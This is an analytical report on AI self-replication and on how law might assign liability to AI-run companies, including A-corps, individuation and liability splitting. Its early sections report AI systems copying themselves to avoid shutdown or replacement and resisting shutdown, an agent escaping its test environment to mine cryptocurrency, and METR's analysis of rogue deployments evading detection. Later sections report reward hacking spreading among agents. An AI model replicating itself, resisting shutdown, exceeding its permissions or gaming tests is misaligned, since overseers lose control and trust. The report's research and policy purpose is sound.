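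The second complaint is more serious. If a model in a datacentre makes the decisions, switching it off stops the spread, however many TV boxes are involved. But Zhou and Freeman say small replicators may be months away, so the critics' point limits what the experiments prove without contradicting the forecast.

The Dispute Index reports that researchers ran a small model across 15 TV boxes in one experiment. A copy that needs several cheap devices like these requires a separate break-in for each, and it may fail if a few owners unplug them. A model small enough to run on such devices is also less likely to be good at earning money.

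### Whether a system would try

The ability to self-replicate matters less if no AI system uses it. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate themselves up to October 2025.

Other researchers have seen AI systems try to copy themselves in scenarios the researchers designed. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In another, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that a new model would replace them. Pan and colleagues observed that some systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, after the systems found signs that people intended to shut them down.

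These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a model may copy itself when an experiment makes copying the obvious way to finish its task, yet never do so in normal use. However, an AI agent that runs a company could face such a situation without an experimenter creating it. If its goal is to keep a shop open and its hosting contract is about to end, making a second copy of itself would be a sensible precaution.

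A system could also copy itself because a person told it to, without any motive of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems. The Palisade demonstration needed one instruction at the start, which each copy passed to the next.

### How reviewers judge the evidence

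Reviews published in 2026 are more cautious than the headlines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems would have to combine several abilities for a long time in real conditions to cause a loss of control, and that this was "beyond current systems". Three months later, Palisade's chain combined hacking and copying, which weakened that conclusion, but it did so for only a few hours and against easy targets.

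*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence that does not mean the risk is low. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it omits nearly all the improvement in Palisade's results. The *Singapore Consensus* treats the replication studies, including Palisade's, as evidence about particular abilities, not full loss of control.

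AI companies now give replication less weight in their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped that trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company may release a model. The companies may still test for it, but under these rules a high score would not by itself delay a release.

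### A simple model of growth

One successful copy doesn't create a lasting population. Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a month, costs *c* dollars a month to run, and can set up another copy for *s* dollars. It has *r* − *c* dollars left each month to spend on new copies, which pays for (*r* − *c*)/*s* of them. If *d* is the share of copies that somebody shuts down each month, then:

monthly growth = (*r* − *c*)/*s* − *d*

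If each copy earns $1,200 a month and costs $1,000 a month to run, it has $200 left, which is a fifth of the $1,000 needed to set up a new copy. The population therefore grows by 20% a month. If people shut down 25% of the copies each month, it shrinks by 5% a month instead.

| Earnings per copy | Set-up cost | Share shut down each month | Monthly growth | 100 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
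| $1,200 | $1,000 | 0% | 20% | 892 |
| $1,200 | $1,000 | 25% | −5% | 54 |
| $1,100 | $1,000 | 0% | 10% | 314 |
| $1,200 | $500 | 25% | 15% | 535 |

Running costs are $1,000 in every row. The population shrinks if copies are removed faster than the rest can pay for new ones, even if some are never caught. Cutting earnings by about 8%, from $1,200 to $1,100, halves the growth rate. A copy that earns less than its running costs pays for no new copies and stops when its savings run out. Evidence so far from AI-run businesses suggests that most copies would start out in this position.

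The model assumes that each copy earns the same amount no matter how many copies there are. In a small market, copies selling the same service would drive down each other's prices. If every additional 100 copies lowered each copy's monthly earnings by $10, starting from $1,200, growth would stop at 2,000 copies even if none were shut down.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that when copies collaborate, their population can take off once it passes a threshold. In a simple model, a copy might earn $1,100 working alone but $1,400 in a group of fifty. If 25% of copies were shut down each month, the number of isolated copies would fall by 15% a month, while the group would grow by 15%. Shutting copies down before they reach the threshold would then be far more effective than waiting.

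Copies on stolen machines have no rent or set-up costs, so money no longer limits their spread. It depends instead on how often they can break into suitable devices and how quickly people remove them. Zhou and Freeman suggest that copies on household devices might take days to double in number. If they doubled every five days, 100 copies would become 6,400 in a month, and defenders would have to remove about 13% of them every day to keep the number steady.

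### METR's case that nothing decisive stands in the way

In November 2024 METR considered what might stop "rogue" AI agents, meaning agents that no person or organisation controls, from multiplying. Its analysis, which Longterm Wiki stores and summarises, found no decisive barrier to their reaching the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. The argument has three main premises:

1. Agents could earn enough money, by crime if necessary.
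2. They could obtain advanced chips without any legal standing.
3. Once they had spread their computing across hidden sites, the authorities would find it impractical to locate and shut down.

METR's researchers originally expected earning money to be an obstacle for AI systems trying to keep their copies running. They changed their minds partly because of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. AI systems that captured 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Renting 10,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year, so this income could support a large operation.

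The 5% figure is the weak point, because it assumes that AI agents would compete successfully with experienced criminals. Newer evidence gives this assumption little support. Qwen's false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' experiment brought in nothing, but this is a weak test because the researchers voided them and had not set out to measure fraud. Mining cryptocurrency is a more direct route to income. According to Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

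Cryptocurrency makes the premise more plausible in one respect, because an agent can hold it without a bank's identity checks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services, including computing power. But an agent still has to earn the cryptocurrency. In the growth model, crime would raise the copies' earnings, but it would also raise the rate at which they are shut down, because victims and police would have a reason to stop them.

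The premise about chips looks stronger than it did in 2024. METR suggested that agents could buy retail hardware or sign contracts through shell companies. A software-controlled company of the kind Bayern describes could serve as the shell and would also give the agents legal capacity. Palisade's experiments added hacking as a third route. However, retail hardware needs somebody to plug it in, a company leaves records, and the owner of a hacked machine may notice that it has slowed down. The agents would also need many more chips than a single copy does, and large numbers of chips are harder to hide.

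Evidence on detection is mixed. Zhou and Freeman's household replicator would have no central point to switch off, which supports METR's premise. But METR assumes that the agents are as good at security as human experts. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's own researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, which the summary puts at more than 10,000 advanced chips.

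METR has since examined more capable systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

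Agents inside a company have some advantages over those in METR's 2024 analysis, because the chips are already there and somebody else pays for them. But their developer can search the computers and cut the power, which would be hard to do to copies scattered across several countries. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

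## Which AI system is the legal actor when there are many copies

Someone harmed by one copy of an AI system needs a defendant. That defendant must have a name, be able to receive court papers and still exist when the court gives judgment, which can be years later. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a US appeals court's 1984 statement that "robots cannot be sued". Anyone who wants to hold the software itself responsible must first settle what counts as one AI system, a question called individuation.

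Leibo and colleagues argue that a legal person must be addressable, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Humans have bodies and identity documents, and companies have registrations and headquarters, but software has no natural equivalent. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, and an operator can alter, combine or delete them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out low-cost agents to test nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The low-cost agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent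 that authorised the connection. The story involves one AI actor or dozens, depending on how one counts.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI agent's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification picks out a group of AI agents with a stable, shared set of goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They argue that the law needs both, much as it can punish both a violent shop worker and a careless employer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* casts doubt on the need to hold the software itself liable, arguing that the law on compensating victims has enough workarounds to keep treating AI systems as objects, at least for now. If so, thin identification may be enough.

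### Five candidates for the legal unit

The law could treat any of five things as the actor, with different results for contracts, punishment and property.

| Legal unit | Contracts | Punishment | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | One copy's promise binds every copy | Deleting or retraining the model affects all its users | All copies' earnings belong to one owner |
| A running copy | The promise may end with the conversation | A court can stop the copy but rarely collect money | Its property needs a new owner when it stops |
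| A persistent agent | The agent keeps its promises on record | A court can empty or freeze its accounts | The agent owns what is in its accounts |
| The whole group | Any authorised copy binds the rest | All the copies share the penalty | The copies share one fund |
| A company | The company is the party | A court can fine or dissolve the company | The company owns everything, and its members own the company |

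Weights are easy to identify, because two files can be checked for an exact match. But identical weights can behave very differently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents running on one OpenAI model a programming task that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat. Thousands of unrelated businesses may also rent the same model, and deleting it because one of them misused it would take it away from the rest. The weights are the right target for legal action when every copy has the same fault, as in a product recall.

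It is hard to say where one running copy of a model begins and ends. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that a data centre in New York may process one message in a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. They therefore prefer to count the model as it runs through one conversation as a single entity, whichever machines it runs on, although they take seriously two alternatives based on the character, or persona, that a model adopts.

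A single conversation can switch models halfway through. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the AI system we talk to with the conversation's thread of memory, which can continue after a switch. Beckmann and Butlin would count a new individual after the switch. All three are trying to identify minds, whereas a court mainly needs a defendant that lasts. On either view, a conversation that closes after ten minutes would make a poor defendant, though its log may be excellent evidence.

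Leibo and colleagues focus on the persistent agent, which combines a model with its history, data, tools and connecting code. This is probably what customers have in mind when they deal with "the same" assistant every week. It can remember a contract and pay damages from an account. But its memory and passwords are files that can be copied, so a copy can have the same claim to be the agent as the original.

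Treating the whole group as the actor removes the need to find the guilty copy. Leibo and colleagues describe a version in which the agent that caused the harm faces the heaviest sanction, its supervisors face lighter ones, and its peers go on probation if they failed to monitor it. But deciding who belongs to the group is difficult. In the internet story, the group could include the 17 copies, the other company's model and the cheap agents, even though they all worked together for only twenty minutes.

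A company avoids most of these difficulties because a public filing defines its boundaries. People can tell which company made a contract without deciding whether today's software is the same as yesterday's. The remaining problem is deciding which software can act for the company.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. Delaware's proposed AIC is similar, but its owner could be another company, and only the owner could start a lawsuit in the AIC's name.

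An A-corp would turn the acts of many agents into the acts of one legal person as follows:

1. The owner gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures.
2. The manager gives other agents tokens, which carry limited permissions. One copy might be able to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
3. A bank or supplier checks an agent's signature against a public registry and confirms that its token covers the transaction.
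4. If both checks succeed, the act is legally the A-corp's.

Of the fifty copies, those with the key or a suitable token can bind the company. The supplier doesn't need to know how many copies there are. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the token back to the manager and then to the human owner.

Employers can sometimes defend themselves by arguing that a member of staff exceeded their authority. An A-corp could not make that argument about one of its agents, because the law would not recognise the agent as a separate actor. This rule protects customers, but it makes the key very valuable. Read literally, it would let anyone who stole the key bind the company.

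Signatures also work better for contracts than for accidents or crimes. A drone hitting a pedestrian would not normally involve a signature, and an agent breaking into a computer is unlikely to present its token. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and want the law eventually to require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps. Criminals could ignore the requirement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds that the proposal still has gaps, so the law must also consider holding the user directly liable.

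Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default. Owners would still be personally liable if they directed the wrongdoing or negligently created a harmful system.

Blycha and colleagues propose a rival scheme in which AI systems remain legal objects, each registered to one or more identified legal persons. Their definition of an AI agent includes copies that an agent makes of itself and systems of several agents acting together. The scheme would provide thin identification without a new kind of company, but the software would have no property of its own to lose.

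### Why the agents are supposed to police one another

The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would also solve thick identification without anyone having to study the software's goals. An AI agent needs resources, especially computing power, to achieve almost any goal. If the A-corp holds those resources and a court can take them, a manager pursuing a long-term goal has a reason to stop other agents from wasting them or causing harm.

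Suppose the manager's task is to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy's task is to book one to Copenhagen. They have the same weights but different goals. The manager might let the other copy compare taxi prices but not spend money, and expand its permissions only once it had proved reliable. The manager would share full control only with agents it was confident had the same goals.

Managers will make mistakes, and Arbel and colleagues expect competition to deal with these. An A-corp that gives the wrong agent control will lose its money and be unable to pay for computing. The survivors will tend to be companies whose agents work towards consistent goals. This requires an agent only to act in ways that protect its resources, not to feel fear or greed.

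The incentive to police subordinates is strongest when they harm their own company. A manager that needs money for computing has a good reason to stop a subordinate from stealing it, but less reason to stop misconduct that makes the company money. Suppose a misleading advertisement would earn $50,000 and carry a 10% risk of a $200,000 judgment. The expected penalty is $20,000, so a manager concerned only with the company's funds would let the advertisement run. The incentive works in such cases only if penalties are large and likely enough to outweigh the profit, and if the company can pay them.

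The owner can also weaken the incentive. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that owners might take the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. An agent that expects to lose the money has less reason to protect it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner's power to close the A-corp also means that an AI system running it would not be emancipated.

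There is little direct evidence on whether agents would respond to the incentive. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but reacting to a penalty in a simulation is easier than supervising hundreds of agents for a year. Copies may be easy to trust because they share goals, but they can share blind spots too, as the AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive did in Anthropic's shop experiment.

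Vaid's study, which comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, gives a better idea of how misconduct spreads. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked the agents' code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in their team's records also cheated, perhaps because the records still showed them a method that worked.

Warnings were more effective. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate do so, but only 12 did when an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat. An A-corp's manager would therefore do better to remove bad examples and explain why they are wrong than to just reject them.

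The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, since other researchers found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI model.

None of these agents had money or computing power at stake, so the study didn't test the A-corp incentive. It shows that agents don't reliably police one another without that incentive. An A-corp would have to change this behaviour, and nobody appears to have tested whether one could.

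Competition between A-corps may also work too slowly. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the proposal, argues that market selection penalizes harm after it happens instead of preventing it. If an A-corp poisons a water supply and goes bankrupt, other companies learn from its failure, but the victims get little help. Selection also removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that break the law. The critique still supports the cryptographic registry and recommends that legislators adopt it separately.

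Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to discourage secret copying. A copy outside the company would have no key and no money, and computing firms would prefer customers they could sue. They say stored weights are harmless until somebody runs them, like DNA in a test tube. Their argument is reasonable for copies that rent computing power, but not for copies that run on hacked machines.

### Three hard cases

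The five candidates give different answers when somebody copies an AI system, when one copy causes harm and when a new model takes over.

| Legal unit | Copied after signing a contract | One of a thousand copies causes harm | Model replaced overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every copy in the world owes the work | Every copy bears the penalty | The old model still owes the work |
| A running copy | Only the original owes it | Only that copy is liable | The party to the contract has gone |
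| A persistent agent | Two agents can claim to be the signer | That agent pays from its account | The contract survives if the memory and accounts do |
| The whole group | Both copies owe it together | The shared fund pays | The contract survives if the group does |
| A company | The company owes it once | The company pays | The contract is unaffected |

**Copying after a contract.** Suppose an AI agent agrees to translate a manual for $5,000, and its operator then copies it, including its memory, so both copies have a record of agreeing. The customer wants one translation and one invoice. If the legal unit is a running copy, the original owes the work, but the operator could delete the original and argue that the remaining copy never agreed to anything. If the legal unit is the whole group of copies, the customer can demand the translation from either one, but the copies need to coordinate,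 and whether they do may depend on their goals. An agent whose goal is to get the manual translated should accept its copy doing the work, while one whose goal is to do the work itself may compete for the job.

If a company signed the contract, it owes one translation however many copies of the AI system it runs. The operator should still check what was copied. If the files included the private key, both copies can now make contracts for the company, and someone needs to cancel the key and issue a new one. If the second copy goes to work for a new company, the contract stays with the first company, but moving the first company's money to the new one would create a separate problem.

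Suppose a thousand copies of a model answer questions for a pharmacy chain, and one tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. Stopping that copy may prevent another mistake but will not compensate the patient. Penalizing the weights that all the copies share would affect other businesses that use the model. Holding the pharmacy company liable gives the patient a defendant with money, and the company's logs can show what went wrong.

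Whether to stop the other 999 copies depends on why this one misbehaved. If the fault is in the weights, they all have it. If the copy learned the behaviour from another agent, the ones it worked with deserve attention first. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Restarting the affected copies may help. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents that took over with the first agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen a cheat on their first problem.

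Arbel and colleagues use identical human twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why it matters which unit the law punishes. Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them separately. If each values the other's success as much as her own, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on, so the law should punish both.

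Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own. If so, the threat of shutting down one copy out of a thousand would do little to deter them.

A Brazilian court faced the twin problem when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. That is tolerable for two men when one is certainly the father, but if one of a thousand AI copies with separate owners caused harm, the same rule would make 999 innocent owners pay. Twins also have separate bodies and memories, so investigators can often use a witness or a travel record to tell them apart. Two AI copies may share every memory up to the moment of copying,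 and an operator can create another copy after the offence and blame it.

Suppose a company overnight replaces the AI model that manages it but keeps the same name and website. If the weights were the legal person, the old model would still owe customers their deliveries, although it no longer had access to the warehouse. If the legal person were a persistent agent, it might survive the change as long as the new model took over its memory and accounts, but it is unclear how much of the old agent would have to remain. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left.

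A company that replaces its AI model keeps its contracts and debts, as it would after a complete change of staff, so anyone the old model harmed can still sue the company. But the new model may behave differently, so a safety test that the old one passed is weak evidence of how it will behave. Courts may also need the old model's weights. Under Delaware's draft, for example, a court might have to decide what an AI manager could have derived from its training on the day of a sale, which would be hard to test if the company had deleted the model.

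### Why company mergers are only a partial guide

Operators can also combine AI agents, for instance by pooling two agents' memories or averaging the weights of two similar models. Under company law, a company that absorbs another normally takes over the other's property, contracts and debts, and a public filing sets the date of the merger. A similar rule for AI agents would prevent an operator from escaping a debt by merging the agent that owed it into another.

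The comparison to a corporate merger fails because an absorbed company ceases to exist, while both original AI agents can keep running beside the combined one. If each original agent owed $10,000, it is unclear whether the combined agent owes $20,000 and whether the originals still owe anything. An operator could also merge only part of an agent, such as its customer records, and do so every hour without telling anyone. If the two agents worked for different companies, the combined one might hold confidential information from both.

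If debts stay with the companies, no one has to recalculate them when AI systems combine. Two A-corps could combine their software while each remained responsible for its own contracts, just as two firms can share an office without sharing their debts. Each time the combined agent signed something, the companies would still need to agree which of them it was acting for, and the agent's token would record that company.

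## Who pays for harm when companies can be copied at almost no cost

If the defendant is a company, a victim knows whom to sue but also needs the company to have money. LoPucki reported in 2018 that some jurisdictions would form a company in an hour or for $70. One AI system can also run many companies. An owner can therefore keep the risks in some companies and the money in others.

### Why companies take care

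Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them also gives a company a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a drone delivery business has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. A business that had to pay for all the harm would spend $30,000 a year on a safety system that removed the risk.

If the business has only $2 million, it can pay no more than that, so its expected liability is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. The $30,000 safety system would now cost the business more than it saves. The victims bear the other $80,000 of expected harm. A judgment-proof company can therefore be dangerous even if nobody in it intends harm.

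Criminal law covers part of the gap, because a director with no money can still go to prison. But Blycha and colleagues note that "you cannot put an AI system in jail". AI systems have no humanlike bodies or feelings through which a penalty could work. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could try to leave the car to pay the damages, which Chesterman calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

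Leibo and colleagues are more hopeful about personhood, because it could create a target for sanctions. Whether a sanction works depends on what the target has to lose. An AI system that pays for its own computing has a reason to avoid fines, but only up to the value of its company's assets. The threat of dissolving the company adds little deterrence if the system can continue operating through another one.

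### Why a ban might not hold

LoPucki calls a company under a program's sole control an "algorithmic entity" and thinks that nobody should experiment with them. The argument that governments will nevertheless struggle to prevent them has five premises:

1. People will create these companies.
2. The companies will have their greatest advantage in crime.
3. They can move between jurisdictions to escape regulation.
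4. Governments cannot tell which companies have no human in control.
5. Governments compete for company fees, so a ban in one place will send founders to another.

Founders might act out of philanthropy, curiosity or a wish to finance terrorism, but the most important motive here is avoiding liability. A founder could tell a program to maximise financial returns, put it in charge of a company and give up control. If the program later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, although they might prove that the founder was reckless in launching the program.

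A criminal program could encrypt people's files and collect the ransom in bitcoin without a company. But it needs an identity to lease an office or open a bank account. A false human identity requires fraud and may be exposed if someone asks to meet in person. A company gives the program a lawful identity and can send a different employee to every meeting.

Bayern argued that a program with one willing human helper can already do all this, so companies without humans add little risk. LoPucki replies that the helper limits the risk, because almost any human would stop short of complete ruthlessness and the police can threaten a human with prison. Copying the company would also mean finding another trustworthy human or leaving the same one in charge of every copy.

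LoPucki even calls these companies impossible to punish, but weakens the claim by distinguishing a program's goal from its means. Threats cannot make a program abandon its goal, but they may change the means it chooses. That does not help much if the goal is terrorism. If the goal is profit, however, crime is only a means, and a large enough fine should make another means more attractive, provided that the company can pay it. The danger from profit-seeking software is then mostly a familiar one, that the company has too little capital to pay.

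LoPucki illustrates mobility with ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. If a program had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction does not ban them is about 65%. Property is harder to move than software, and LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever stays within its borders.

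The political scientist J.C. Sharman and others tested how easily people can obtain anonymous companies. They sent 7,462 requests for them to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada corporation and opened an account for it at one of the five biggest US banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an out-of-date address.

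The premise about fees matters most because it explains why governments would not fix the other problems. A company can do business almost anywhere under the company law of its home registry, so a government that banned software-controlled companies would lose their fees without getting rid of the companies. LoPucki concludes that a ban would work only if governments also regulated AI systems directly, required every company to disclose its real owners and traced money internationally in real time. He doubts that they will manage this before a catastrophe.

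Events since 2018 have partly supported this pessimism. LoPucki cited an estimate that a federal bill on disclosing owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a similar measure, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, so competition for fees had not made reform impossible. But Buesing (2026) points out in *The Super-Entity That Owns the World* that domestic companies no longer have to tell the federal government who really owns them.

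The argument is weaker outside company law. Banks, hosting firms and countries where a company wants to trade can all refuse to deal with it, regardless of what its home registry allows. The advantage in crime is also still a prediction, and AI agents have so far mostly struggled to make money at all.

### Companies that pass their money to one another

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, have applied similar worries to the companies that Delaware and Argentina are considering. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any rights for AI systems would put humans on a slippery slope towards losing power. Hoel and Aguirre call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp.

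An M-corp would not need any new rights. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that companies have collected many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on US elections, and that an AI system running a company can use them all. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but those bans would not stop an ordinary company run by software.

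*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) recounts Hoel and Aguirre's main worry about liability, a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker operates many fake identities on a computer network, except that here every identity is a real company with the right to sue.

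Suppose a regulator seeks a $5 million fine from an M-corp that has $4 million. Before the court rules, the M-corp pays $3.9 million to a sister company for "consulting". Courts can generally reverse payments that a debtor makes to escape its creditors, so the regulator can try to recover the money from the sister company. By then, the sister company has split the money between two other companies in different countries, and the regulator may need a new claim in each country. An order freezing the M-corp's bank account would have been more useful, but only if the regulator had obtained it before the first payment and the M-corp kept its money in a bank.

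Human fraudsters already move assets between shell companies to avoid paying for harm. AI systems would make each extra transfer cheaper for a group of companies, while a regulator would still need lawyers and a court with jurisdiction over each recipient. This difference in cost is the most persuasive part of the scenario, although nobody appears to have documented a group of AI-run companies moving assets this way. The scenario also assumes that AI systems can manage money and litigation well across many companies.

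Dissolving the companies would be lawful but slow. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that switching off an AI-run corporation raises no hard question about rights, because governments create corporations and can lawfully dissolve them. But a regulator in California cannot dissolve a company incorporated in the Marshall Islands. It could only shut the company out of the local market and seize any assets that remained there.

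Proving a crime could be difficult too. A corporation's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and prosecutors would have to infer an M-corp's intentions from reasoning logs that might run to millions or billions of documents. Markovic adds that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Presuming intent, as Delaware's draft does, would help claimants, but it would not recover money that had already left the company.

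### Splitting one business into a hundred

An owner does not need to rush to move money out of a risky company that never had much. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood for an AI system as a financial arrangement that separates its assets from its owner's and caps what the owner can lose. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

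The drone business described earlier has $2 million in capital and a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm. Suppose the owner divides it among 100 companies, each with one drone and $20,000. The drones are no safer, so there is still about a 1% chance each year that one of them will cause the harm, but the victim can now collect only $20,000. The group expects to pay 1% of that, or $200 a year, while the expected harm stays at $100,000.

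| Companies | Capital in each | Group expects to pay each year | Expected harm each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $200 | $100,000 |

Before the split, the owner would have paid $15,000 a year for equipment that removed the risk, because it would have saved the owner $20,000. After the split, the same equipment saves the owner only $200, so the owner does not buy it.

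Zucca finds that an owner can put a few units in each company and still keep most of the liability shield. In the drone example, 20 companies with five drones each save the owner $19,000 a year in expected damages, compared with $19,800 for 100 companies.

Fees limit splitting but may not prevent it. Delaware's draft would charge each AIC $1,000 a year, so 100 of them would cost $100,000, far more than the split could save. With four companies, however, the owner would pay $4,000 in fees and expect to pay $5,000 in damages, for a total of $9,000, less than half the $21,000 that a single company would cost.

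Requiring a minimum amount of capital in each company, as Delaware's draft also does, has a similar weakness. To keep the group's expected payment at $20,000, the law would have to require $2 million in each of the 100 companies, or $200 million for a business that started with $2 million. A requirement that high would also shut out small businesses that had never split into several companies.

Zucca proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control. The victim could then collect from the whole $2 million, and splitting would save the owner nothing. This would also help against M-corps that pass money to one another, because the sister companies' assets could still be used to pay the fine.

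The difficulty is proving that the companies are under common control. LoPucki notes that US law does not treat a corporate group as a legal entity, so a claimant normally has to start by suing one company. A court may look past the separate companies if one person controls them all, but there may be no such person if copies of a program control them. Legislators could define common control to include control by copies of the same AI system, but unrelated businesses that rent the same model should not have to pay one another's debts. Shared money, instructions or access keys would be better evidence of a group than shared weights.

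Treating the group as one firm restores the $20,000 incentive but leaves the other $80,000 of expected harm with the victims. Making the owner personally liable could cover the remainder if the owner had at least $10 million. It would not help against a zero-member LLC or an owner with few assets. Unlimited liability might also deter people from investing in businesses they do not run. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose are a compromise, since their owners would be personally liable only for their own wrongdoing or negligence.

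Markovic explains that California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. A founder who launched a program and then left it to run unattended could not use that defence.

Under AB 316, the victim still has to establish a claim, for instance by showing that the founder was negligent, and the founder can still dispute what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. Even without the defense that the law removes, each of the 100 drone companies would have only $20,000 to pay damages.

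### When one defect strikes every company

Splitting a business into separate companies does not make their software independent. Zucca points out that many AI entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Suppose the fault is in the model that steers all 100 drones. Each company still has a 0.01% chance a year of causing $10 million of harm, but now either all of them fail or none does.

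| | Drones fail separately | One defect strikes all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any harm in a year | About 1% | 0.01% |
| Harm when it happens | Usually $10 million | $1 billion |
| What the companies at fault can pay | Usually $20,000 | $2 million |
| Expected harm each year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Group expects to pay each year | $200 | $200 |

The yearly averages are identical, but the shared defect could leave victims with $998 million in unpaid claims at once. Treating the 100 companies as one firm would not get victims more money, because each company is already paying everything it has.

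Compulsory insurance seems like the natural answer, and it works well even when an owner splits a business into many companies. The premium would depend on the harm a company might cause, not on its capital. Each drone company would pay about $1,000 a year plus the insurer's costs, so the group would pay roughly $100,000 however the owner divided it. If the insurer could check the drones' safety and charge less for safer ones, the owner would also have a reason to take care.

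This works as long as failures are independent. Each year, an insurer covering 100 such groups, or 10,000 companies, would collect about $10 million and expect about one $10 million claim. If all 10,000 companies used the same model and failed together, the insurer would collect the same premiums and usually pay nothing. But about once in 10,000 years it would owe $100 billion, which no reserve built from those premiums could cover.

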